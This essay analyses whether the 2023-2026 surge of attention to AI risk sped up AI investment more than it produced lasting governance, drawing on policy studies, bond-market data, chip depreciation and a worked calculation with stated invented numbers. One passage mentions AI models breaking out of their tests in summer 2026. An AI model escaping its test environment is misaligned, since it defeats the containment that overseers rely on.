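The same data suggest that the race argument came from political leaders rather than the public. About 13% of the tweets from Congress presented AI as a competition between countries, compared with 4% of the public's. Ethical concerns in those years had a limited effect on policy. *Looking Through a Policy Window* finds that American officials adopted the language of AI ethics but added it to a strategy that remained mostly economic and geopolitical.

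Experts may lead politicians as well as the public. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. From 2022 the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, so the Swedish debate did not turn mainly to extinction even in the year of the extinction statement. The sample is small, but it is consistent with officials responding to experts.

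Correlations between attention and laws can mislead. *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025) compares the number of AI laws in each state with public interest in tools like ChatGPT and suggests that the laws may increase the interest. Public interest could equally lead states to pass laws, or both could be higher in states with more technology companies.

### Expectations of AGI and investment

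Nobody has directly measured how much of the data-centre boom comes from belief in AGI. The closest evidence concerns government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Yields on long-term US bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

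This suggests that investors take very powerful AI seriously, but interest rates moved in the opposite direction from what a simple model predicts. In that model, the long-term rate is roughly r = ρ + γg + p, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The yearly probability of an outcome that makes savings worthless, either extinction or unlimited abundance, is p. Expecting AGI should raise g or p, and therefore r. Instead, with γ = 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in g or 0.098 points in p. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as that AI makes wealthy people richer and they put some of the gains into safe bonds.

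*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) weakens the case further. In its sample of 47 model releases, yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models but rose by about as much around open ones, for a combined effect near zero. If markets were simply reacting to AI progress, open and closed models should have had similar effects. Whether forecasters had moved the date of AGI also made no clear difference.

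Even if yields really fell, the drop would explain little of the spending. Borrowing costs 0.1 percentage points lower would save $27 million a year on a $27 billion project the size of Meta's Hyperion, too little to determine whether a company builds it.

Theories of how belief could have a larger effect are easier to find than measurements of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which people will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth, which gives them a reason to compete for wealth before that labour arrives. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI keep investors interested for unusually long because they concern a future too distant and vague to check, and that they also make regulation look obsolete. The paper relies on statements by industry leaders,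 which show that they make such promises but not how much money the promises attract. Its doubts about AGI's feasibility also look much weaker after the progress of 2026, and AI companies now have many paying customers.

### Commercial success as the rival explanation

The main alternative to explanations based on warnings or belief in AGI is that AI products succeeded, and their success attracted attention, investment and regulation at the same time. This explains much, including the rapid growth in state bills after 2022 and the executives' constant talk of unmet demand. It also fits the public's preference for talking about jobs and children.

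But a popular product doesn't explain why some of the rules are about catastrophe, including AI that copies itself. It also doesn't explain a summit on severe risks, or a California bill sponsored by the group behind the extinction statement. The influence of the warnings is easiest to see in these cases.

Commercial success also does not explain why concern about extinction fell during 2024, while the products kept improving and investment grew. OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI years before they had a popular product, so belief in AGI helped to create the commercial boom, and the boom does not make that belief unnecessary as an explanation.

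### Attention's part in each case

In the table below, "large" means that the development would probably not exist in anything like its present form by December 2026 without that kind of attention. "Partial" means that the attention clearly changed its content, size or timing, and "small" means that it made little difference. The executive orders have separate rows because their causes differ so much.

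Alarm at what a model has already done, such as the reaction to Mythos, counts in neither column. The grade for capital spending is the most debatable, because excitement about AI is hard to separate from demand for it.

| Development | Warnings about danger | Excitement about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Summits and company promises | Large: the first summit answered the extinction statement | Partial: turned later summits towards investment |
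| Safety institutes | Partial: strengthened the focus on severe risks | Partial: ChatGPT showed ministers how little they knew |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Partial: helped add duties on catastrophic risks | Partial: expanded plans that predate ChatGPT |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Large: grew out of a bill that campaigners sponsored | Small: mostly led to other kinds of AI bill |
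| Biden's executive order | Partial: influenced the tests developers had to report | Partial: added urgency to earlier plans |
| Trump's 2026 testing order | Small: officials reacted to Mythos itself | Small: the wish to stay ahead delayed it |
| Capital spending | Small: executives cite customers and rivals | Partial: customers and the older trend explain much |
| Export controls on chips | Small: the first rules came earlier | Unknown: may have influenced later rounds |
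| Race argument | Unknown: some who feared AGI chose to race | Partial: made AGI the prize in an older argument |

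## Whether governance is easier to undo than investment

If attention to AI fades, the governance and investment it encouraged may fade at different speeds. On a pessimistic view, politicians repeal laws while data centres keep running, so each surge of attention leaves the world with more AI and little more control over it. This claimed difference is called the ratchet asymmetry, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

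The argument has four premises: attention rises and falls, each rise brings both governance and investment, governance weakens when attention falls, and investment doesn't. If all four are true, surges favour acceleration over time, even when a surge at first produces as much governance as investment.

### The theory on each side

Anthony Downs, an American political economist, described how public attention fades in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. People discover a problem with alarm and expect a quick solution, then lose interest when they realise what the solution would require. Concern about AI has followed this cycle only loosely so far. Concern about extinction fell in 2024 but recovered, and concern about AI in daily life has hardly changed since it jumped in 2023. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes founded while interest is high almost always persist, and often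 still have some effect after the public has moved on, which counts against the ratchet.

The claim that attention to AI drives investment is weaker than it seems. Executives mostly cite customers and rivals as their reasons for investing, and only about a third of the spending forecast for 2026 is above the pre-ChatGPT trend. If companies would have built a data centre without the surge of attention, it should not be counted as a harm of the surge, even if it outlasts a law.

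The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why investment is hard to reverse. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build, and in a year the company will learn whether it is worth $150 million or $60 million, which are equally likely. Building now has an expected profit of $5 million. Waiting, and building only if it turns out to be worth $150 million, has an expected profit of $25 million, less whatever the company loses by starting late. Doubt about future rules therefore makes companies hesitate before they build. Once the data centre is built, its cost is sunk, and the company will keep it running as long as income exceeds running costs, even if it never earns back the $100 million. Politics should therefore affect planned data centres much more than finished ones.

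David Collingridge reached a similar conclusion about whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Still, governments sometimes remove an entrenched technology. Nuclear reactors can run for decades, but Germany shut eight in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed its last three in 2023.

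In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments take new powers in wars and depressions and afterwards give back only some of them. Governments can later use the remaining powers for unexpected purposes. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. Similarly, Biden's reporting duty for AI developers rested on a Korean War law, and the likely basis for the block on Fable 5 was a law on exports. Higgs considered this growth in government power dangerous, but it is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI governance will vanish. His cases mostly concern broad executive powers, though, and a duty to publish a safety plan is a much smaller measure.

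In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked which reforms last. Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986, but later Congresses opened new ones. Airline deregulation survived, partly because Congress had abolished the old regulator and new airlines had grown up under the new rules. A reform is safest if it breaks up the groups that could reverse it and gives other people a reason to defend it, such as investments they made expecting it to last.

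Few groups have an interest in keeping SB 53. A requirement to hire outside auditors would have created an industry with such an interest, but legislators removed that requirement. Developers that have paid for safeguards may want their rivals bound too, which could be one reason OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August. Data centres have many more defenders, including chipmakers, power companies, lenders, and counties that want the tax revenue.

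### A law and a chip after five years

If a law has a 10% chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a company writes off its chips evenly over the same five years, they are worth nothing on its books at the end.

| Years since the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law is still in force | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| Book value of the chips | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
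| Rent the chips can earn, if it falls 18% a year | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 37% |

Five years is a realistic period for writing off servers in company accounts. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that the largest cloud companies used to write off servers over three or four years and now take five or six. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. Around the same time, Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry has accused the industry of overstating its profits by about $176 billion over three years by using longer periods. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies that plan to replace their machines at different times can honestly choose different periods.

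Chips keep working for longer than that. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, finds that cloud companies have retired older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, and that one research cluster had to replace fewer than 1% of its cards a year. Rental prices fall in the meantime. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and six years later the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Running the chip costs about 40 cents an hour, so its owner still has good reason to keep it on. Prices can also rise. Yearly contracts for the newer H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, as demand exceeded supply.

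Measured by rent, the chips keep 37% of their earning power after five years, still less than the law's 59%. The two would be equal if the yearly risk of repeal were 18%. An executive order's average risk is close to that, at about 16% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/4)), if the White House changes party at half of all presidential elections and the new president always revokes the order.

For a ratchet to work, gains must also accumulate from one surge to the next. Suppose a surge every five years adds one unit, and a share s of the total survives until the next surge. After many surges, the total approaches 1/(1 − s), which is about 2.4 units for the law and 1.6 for the chips. If 95% survived, the total would approach 20. Hardware alone is a weak ratchet because too little of its value survives between surges.

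These figures somewhat overstate how long laws last, since officials can stop enforcing a law without repealing it. The 10% is also only an assumption. The figures leave out replacement chips, though companies buy new ones all the time. By Zeoli's calculation, when the stock of chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger. The computing power available for AI will stay high only if companies keep buying chips, so the ratchet must depend on whatever makes them continue.

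### What lasts longer than chips

Knowledge lasts longest. No law could withdraw the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Old weights matter less over time, since a model from 2023 is of little help to anyone building the next one, but an open model that could help someone make a weapon would remain dangerous until defences caught up. Governance also produces lasting knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute has made its testing software public, so others could keep using it if the institute closed.

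Trained staff are less permanent because they move where the money and computing power are. If the boom ended, some would leave the field, and a few would probably join the testing institutes, which now struggle to match company salaries.

Investment in power plants and grid connections is harder to undo. A gas plant can run for decades, through several generations of chips. Once a site has permits, power and cooling, the owner can refill it with new chips much faster than a newcomer could build a site, so even a half-empty data centre makes a later acceleration easier.

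A Federal Reserve measure of borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026)). The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies alone will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Much of this debt will outlast the chips it pays for. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that most of the bonds these companies issued in 2025 run for more than five years. In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond.

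Leases add at least as much. Fortune (2026) reported that month that, by the rating agency Moody's count, five American companies had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. The Federal Reserve's more recent figure is above $1 trillion. Microsoft's commitments of this kind rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to the financial news service 9fin. The Bank of England puts the largest companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). That total overstates what they owe today because it includes payments due years from now and guarantees that may never cost anything.

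A company with debts and leases has to earn money from its data centres, so it will keep them running and resist rules that might leave them idle. But lenders can't make the company build more, and heavy borrowing makes an investment boom easier to stop. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin published in January, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the BIS was warning that disappointing returns could cause a sudden loss of financing and a "protracted investment bust".

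Investment also gives politicians a reason to protect the AI boom, whatever they think of AI. AI investment accounted for about a third of American economic growth this year, according to Palihapitiya (2026), in *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?*, and many Americans own shares in AI companies through their pensions. But the industry's supporters don't always win elections. Elon Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect more Republicans in November 2026 and failed. Members of Congress who supported data centres lost their seats more often than those who opposed them, although most of the supporters were Republicans, and Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year.

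### Earlier investment booms

Investors have lost large sums on infrastructure that other people kept using. British railway shares more than halved in value between 1845 and 1850, but by then the country had about 6,000 miles of railway, nearly three times as many as before the mania. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002 with more than $20 billion of assets on its books, later sold a majority stake for $250 million. The cheap fibre later carried video streaming and cloud computing.

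The Federal Reserve has compared the AI build-out with that telecoms boom, but the comparison suits some assets better than others. Companies wrote off steel mills and railway tracks over 40 to 45 years, whereas they write off AI hardware over five or six (Fortune (2026)). About two-thirds of today's spending goes on computing equipment, so a buyer at a bankruptcy sale in 2030 would get a good building, a power supply and many ageing chips. In telecoms too, the fibre lasted while its owners kept replacing the electronics at each end.

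Both booms also show that investment can stop abruptly. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending within a few years of the peak in 2000. The network remained and made later growth cheaper, but hardly anyone added to it for several years. A crash in AI could likewise give governments some years to catch up, although the knowledge and buildings would still be there when investors returned.

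### The sell-off of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters supported restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Nasdaq's hundred largest companies lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026)).

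Investors were worried about both regulation by the new Congress and state limits on data centres, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). The pattern of losses suggests the data centre limits worried them more. An index of chipmakers fell 12% and the chipmaker AMD fell 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which would face most of any new rules on AI models, fell only 2.2% each. In Texas, which has 27% of the country's planned data centre capacity by one bank's estimate, voters had just elected Gina Hinojosa, who promised to pause new approvals.

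The decline had financial causes as well as political ones. AI shares had been falling since early October, and borrowing had become more expensive. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributes the whole two-month decline mainly to doubts that AI will earn enough to justify the investment. Investors were already nervous, which probably made them react more strongly to the election.

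The recovery was uneven. The Nasdaq rose 1.09% the next day (Mollman, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, 2026), and by 11 November the broader S&P 500 had regained almost all its losses from the sell-off (Choe, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*, 2026). Shares then fell again before another rebound, which owed much to the return of Nvidia's chief executive. On 1 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,800 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), about 3.6% below its level just before the sell-off. Nobody can say how much of that gap is due to the election, because so much else happened that month.

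Bond prices are better evidence, because new data centres increasingly depend on borrowing. In the three months to 2 December, the extra interest that investors demand over US government debt rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points on bonds for data-centre projects, but by only 0.15 points for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. On a loan of $27 billion, the cost of Meta's Hyperion, that difference would add about $278 million a year in interest. The three months began well before the election, so the rise also reflects fears of overbuilding.

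Any effect on construction will come later. Palihapitiya, himself an investor, counts nine states with a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause, which together have about 41% of planned American capacity. But the promised pauses cover only new approvals, and builders have already started or roofed roughly half of the capacity due to open in 2027 and 2028. The bank UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. The risk falls on unbuilt projects rather than finished buildings, much as Dixit and Pindyck's theory predicts.

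Politics can therefore move investment, at least on paper. None of the safety laws had shaken markets like this, and the voters who did were mostly worried about electricity bills and water. Their message had reached the White House even before the vote. In August, President Trump said that areas rejecting data centres risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a dividend.

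### Legal form and survival

How easily a government can undo a measure depends largely on its legal form.

| Legal form | Examples | What it takes to undo | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or promise | Summit declarations, Seoul commitments, White House accord | A change of mind | Later declarations said less about severe risks; two developers loosened their promises |
| Executive order | Biden's and Trump's orders on AI | A president's signature | Biden's lasted under 15 months; Trump's is in force |
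| Agency | The British and American testing institutes | A minister's decision or a budget cut | Both survive under new names; the American one no longer publishes tests of American models |
| Statute | The EU's AI Act, SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws | A vote in the legislature, or in Congress to override a state | No repeals; the EU postponed its high-risk rules |

The premise that governance weakens holds for promises and executive orders. Agencies have done better, as Downs would have expected, though the American government kept its institute while taking away some of its usefulness. The statutes have all survived, but they are too new for that to prove much. A law with a 10% yearly risk of repeal would survive its first two years 81% of the time, and one with a 30% risk would survive them about half the time.

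Powers granted by statute are also harder to undo than the decisions made under them. The export control law of 2018 is still in force, but the government has repeatedly used it to tighten and loosen the rules on selling chips to China. The AI Office could keep its power to fine developers for decades without ever using it.

So far, AI laws have lost most of their strength before taking effect. The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither ban became law. California's SB 53 may last a long time partly because it requires little of companies, which gives them less reason to seek its repeal.

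## Judgements of the net effect and a worked calculation

Even a law that lasts may not make up for the acceleration that came with it, so judging the surge means weighing both. Much of this debate concerns an earlier period, when people who feared advanced AI helped found the companies that now build it.

### The founding of the companies, before 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that AI far smarter than humans could kill everyone. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) adds that Yudkowsky originally wanted to bring about superhuman AI sooner and inspired one of DeepMind's cofounders.

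Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, continues the story up to ChatGPT in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that research meant to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising stronger AI, but it also made models much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. The comparison may overstate the method's benefits, because the training had aimed at pleasing raters.

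Other projects followed the same pattern. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because he wanted models strong enough for safety research. Some safety researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. One person involved described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". When the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he persuaded his new colleagues to take large language models seriously too.

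People at each company told themselves that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. Ngo points out that the person most likely to do it was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. This is his best argument, because it weakens the excuse without requiring anyone to know how fast the rest of the industry would have moved. But he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, and says he can't reliably do the reasoning needed to judge this. He is confident only that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power.

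Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for safety researchers, argued in 2025 that nothing else Anthropic's founders did could make up for scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then starting a competitor. He guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. Google had invented the transformer, but its executives declined to invest much more in language models after GPT-3 and treated them as urgent only after ChatGPT came out.

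That evidence shows Google was slow in 2020 and 2021, but not how long it would have stayed slow as computing got cheaper. An Anthropic employee replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that the essay was one-sided. A commenter on Ngo's history who takes a much kinder view of the safety researchers puts the acceleration they caused at two to four years at most, which overlaps with Ellen's guess. The commenter and Ellen disagree less about the amount of time lost than about whether it was worth giving up.

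Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that if the safety movement is responsible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it should also get credit for everything else that came from it, including a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and a body of thought that people now turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thinks these could outweigh the acceleration from all three companies. But he also finds it "pretty plausible" that the movement's efforts to recruit and train people have done strong net harm so far. He thinks such efforts tend to be bad when they lead people into jobs where they gain by building stronger AI, and good when they help others understand the situation.

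Habryka's accounting rule is fair, but it makes much of the early movement's credit depend on what happened after 2022, because the movement's record of concern was worth little until officials started listening.

Two people at Anthropic defend work there in more detail. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, judged the company net positive in expectation because he thought it unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading developer can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". Because he was about to join the company, his doubts may be better evidence than his conclusion.

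Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Ngo that his history left out the benefits. Marks argued that AI could have turned out worse, since today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in text that people can read. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck. He asked Marks to imagine people in 1905 who feared a world war and worked on making weapons more precise to spare civilians, only for the better weapons to attract far more investment. The analogy shows how well-meant work could backfire, but it doesn't establish whether the work on AI did.

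The surge caused none of this history. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before 2022, and their work produced the chatbot that set off the surge. So someone could accept all of Ellen's case and still think the warnings of 2023 did good.

### Verdicts on the surge itself

The strongest argument that the surge did net harm concerns governments. Before 2023, only a few companies were trying to build AGI. Presidents and generals then heard warnings that whoever built it first might dominate the world, and states can do far more damage in a race than companies can. For this reason, one supporter of a pause, writing as politicians began to take notice, gave pause advocacy about a 50% chance of doing net good.

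The best example of a warning that turned into acceleration is still Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, which treated the dangers as serious but recommended racing anyway. Ngo reports that Aschenbrenner's fund recently invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. The outcome that critics of such warnings fear most is a state project to build AGI, but neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have started one so far. Companies would be paying for most of the data centres anyway.

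The opposite judgement, that the surge helped on balance, assumes the companies would have built AI about as fast without any warnings. The world would then have been less prepared without the surge. When models broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, there might have been no government institute able to study them and no safety frameworks to hold companies to. This applies Habryka's argument to a later period, and it is stronger here than for the founding of the companies because the money was already flowing by 2023. Its weak point is the assumption of equal speed, since a world without the warnings would also have had more time if attention brought in even a modest share of the investment.

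A third group thinks the effect was small either way because commercial pressure set the pace of development. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who spends his AI profits on safety, argues that his own investment made little difference. Prominent AI founders raise money easily, he says, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he had refused. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that suggests how strong the commercial pressure already was. In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage rivals and make it harder for new ones to get funding. Restraint by one company didn't achieve much in that market. Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, but OpenAI still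 released its own.

Some critics outside the safety community also thought commercial interests had prevailed over safety. The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) said that May 2024 would be remembered as the month the AI safety movement died. But 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments that month, and most of the binding rules came later, so the column was wrong about the politics, though it may have been right about the pace of AI.

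Another outside critic, New Statesman (2025), complains of a different kind of harm. It calls Yudkowsky an unserious person and says that treating him as a serious one is "to everyone's detriment", a symptom of a debate that keeps straying from technology to the end of the world. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such talk displaces concern about present harms, though it would do real damage if it did.

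The last position is that nobody can know the net effect yet. One reader of Ngo's history expects to stay unsure about the value of early, visible AI progress until some point between AGI and superintelligence. Tallinn says doubt about whether a grant does good or harm comes up regularly in the funding rounds he supports. Uncertainty about the net effect is reasonable, but the evidence is much better for some parts of that effect than for others.

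### A calculation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. They show how the parts fit together and are not estimates.

Suppose that very powerful AI arrives 12 months earlier than it would have without the boom, and that attention caused 10% of this acceleration. Suppose also that each month of lost preparation raises the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Attention then adds 12 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.12 percentage points to that probability.

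To estimate the benefit, suppose that the governance adopted since 2023 would cut the risk by 0.5 points if it still worked when needed. Suppose also that attention caused half of that governance, and that the governance has a 40% chance of lasting long enough. Attention then reduces the risk by 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.10 points.

The net effect is 0.02 percentage points of added risk, or one chance in 5,000, so on these numbers the surge did slight harm. It would break even if the governance gains had a 0.12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.50), or 48%, chance of lasting. Above that, the surge would have done net good.

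The calculation can also use months of delay instead of probabilities of catastrophe. If each month of delay cuts risk by 0.1 points, governance that cuts risk by 0.5 points is worth five months of delay. Attention brought AI forward by 1.2 months and produced half of that governance, which has a 40% chance of lasting, so its contribution to governance is worth one month of delay. The acceleration and the governance gains would balance if the whole package, assuming it lasted, were worth six months of delay.

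This question is easier to argue about. Rules that can stop a dangerous release might well gain six months by themselves, whereas rules that only require companies to publish their plans probably can't. Pessimism about AI also doesn't settle whether the net effect is good, because someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous might multiply both the harm of a lost month and the value of governance by ten, which would leave the sign of the net effect unchanged.

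### Which inputs the evidence constrains

Because each side is a product, changing any one input by slightly more than 20% can reverse the result. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their example values.

| Input | Example | Balances at | Result at a low value | Result at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total acceleration | 12 months | 10 months | 3 months: 0.07 points of net benefit | 24 months: 0.14 points of net harm |
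| Attention's share of it | 10% | 8.3% | 2%: 0.08 benefit | 40%: 0.38 harm |
| Risk added per month | 0.1 points | 0.083 points | 0.01 points: 0.09 benefit | 0.5 points: 0.50 harm |
| Risk that governance would cut | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 0.1 points: 0.10 harm | 3 points: 0.48 benefit |
| Attention's share of governance | 50% | 60% | 20%: 0.08 harm | 80%: 0.04 benefit |
| Chance of lasting until needed | 40% | 48% | 20%: 0.07 harm | 80%: 0.08 benefit |

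The harm is 0.0006 points with all its inputs at their low values and 4.8 points with all of them at their high values. The benefit ranges from 0.004 to 1.92 points. These ranges are too wide to establish whether the net effect is positive or negative, but the calculation can show which disagreements matter.

The evidence constrains the total acceleration fairly well. The four largest spenders forecast spending in 2026 nearly 50% above their trend from before ChatGPT. Spending on that trend grew 32% a year, so it would have taken about 17 more months to reach the same level. AI itself is probably less than 17 months ahead, because data centres take years to build and extra computing brings diminishing returns. But the old trend might have slowed without the boom, so estimates from a few months to two years seem defensible.

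The effect of warnings is easier to estimate than attention's share of the acceleration. Warnings seem to have contributed little to the building of data centres and a good deal to the summits and state laws. If they caused 2% of the acceleration and 30% of the governance gains, their harm was 0.024 points and their benefit 0.06, so they did net good even though attention as a whole did slight harm. This calculation is the more relevant one for people deciding whether to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. On the same assumption about governance, warnings did net harm if they caused more than 5% of the acceleration, which is possible if they did much to persuade governments to race.

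There is still little evidence on how long governance lasts. At a 10% yearly risk of repeal, a law has a 48% chance of surviving seven years. If dangerous models arrive sooner than that, as the pace of AI development in 2026 suggests, the law will more likely than not still exist, though it may not be enforced much.

There is almost no evidence about the other two inputs, the risk added per month and the risk that governance would cut, but they must be consistent with the estimate of total risk. At the example value of 0.1 percentage points a month, 12 months add 1.2 points, so anyone who puts the total risk at 1% cannot use that value.

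Some safety researchers argue that early acceleration reduces risk. In their view, companies that start sooner reach each level of ability with fewer chips available, so progress is slower at the most dangerous stage, when researchers have realistic models to study and officials are paying attention. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has defended his work partly on these grounds. If this argument is right, part of what the calculation counts as harm is a benefit.

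Ngo objects that people used this reasoning to excuse speeding up whatever they were working on, until hardly anything was left to slow progress later. Early success also attracted the money for more chips. A defender replied that even AI that improves its own software would improve more slowly on less hardware. That is true, but hardware isn't scarce in the way it would have to be for the argument to hold. Companies are adding computing power at a record rate just as AI begins to do much of the research, which is close to the worst possible timing for the argument.

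### What the sum leaves out

The calculation omits the medical and economic benefits of faster AI. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly six million die in 1.2 months. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, an added risk of 0.02 percentage points would mean 1.6 million expected deaths. If AI eventually prevented more than about a quarter of all deaths, getting it 1.2 months sooner would save more people alive today than the added risk would be expected to kill. Counting future generations as well changes the answer, because a catastrophe would also prevent their lives, while a short delay would do them little harm.

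Harms short of catastrophe count against acceleration. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less time to adjust, and hospitals and banks have less time to fix their software before hackers get better tools. Some governance reduces these harms, so including them would increase both the harm attributed to acceleration and the benefit attributed to governance. These harms also depend much more on how people use AI than on the month a model arrives.

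The largest omission from the calculation may be later governance. If present attention raises the chance of an effective international agreement by one percentage point, and such an agreement would cut the risk by five points, the expected reduction in risk is 0.05 points, more than twice the deficit in the example. But if attention also raises the chance of a state-run race by one point, and such a race would add five points of risk, the two effects cancel.

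There is some evidence for the first possibility. Voluntary safety frameworks made legal ones easier to pass, and by late 2026 OpenAI was asking California for stricter rules and proposing shared limits on capability. A false alarm of the kind Ó hÉigeartaigh feared in 2023 could have prevented this, but the incidents of 2026 made the warnings look more credible. The evidence for the second possibility is mostly talk so far, though Trump's promise to win the race shows that the talk has reached people who could start one.
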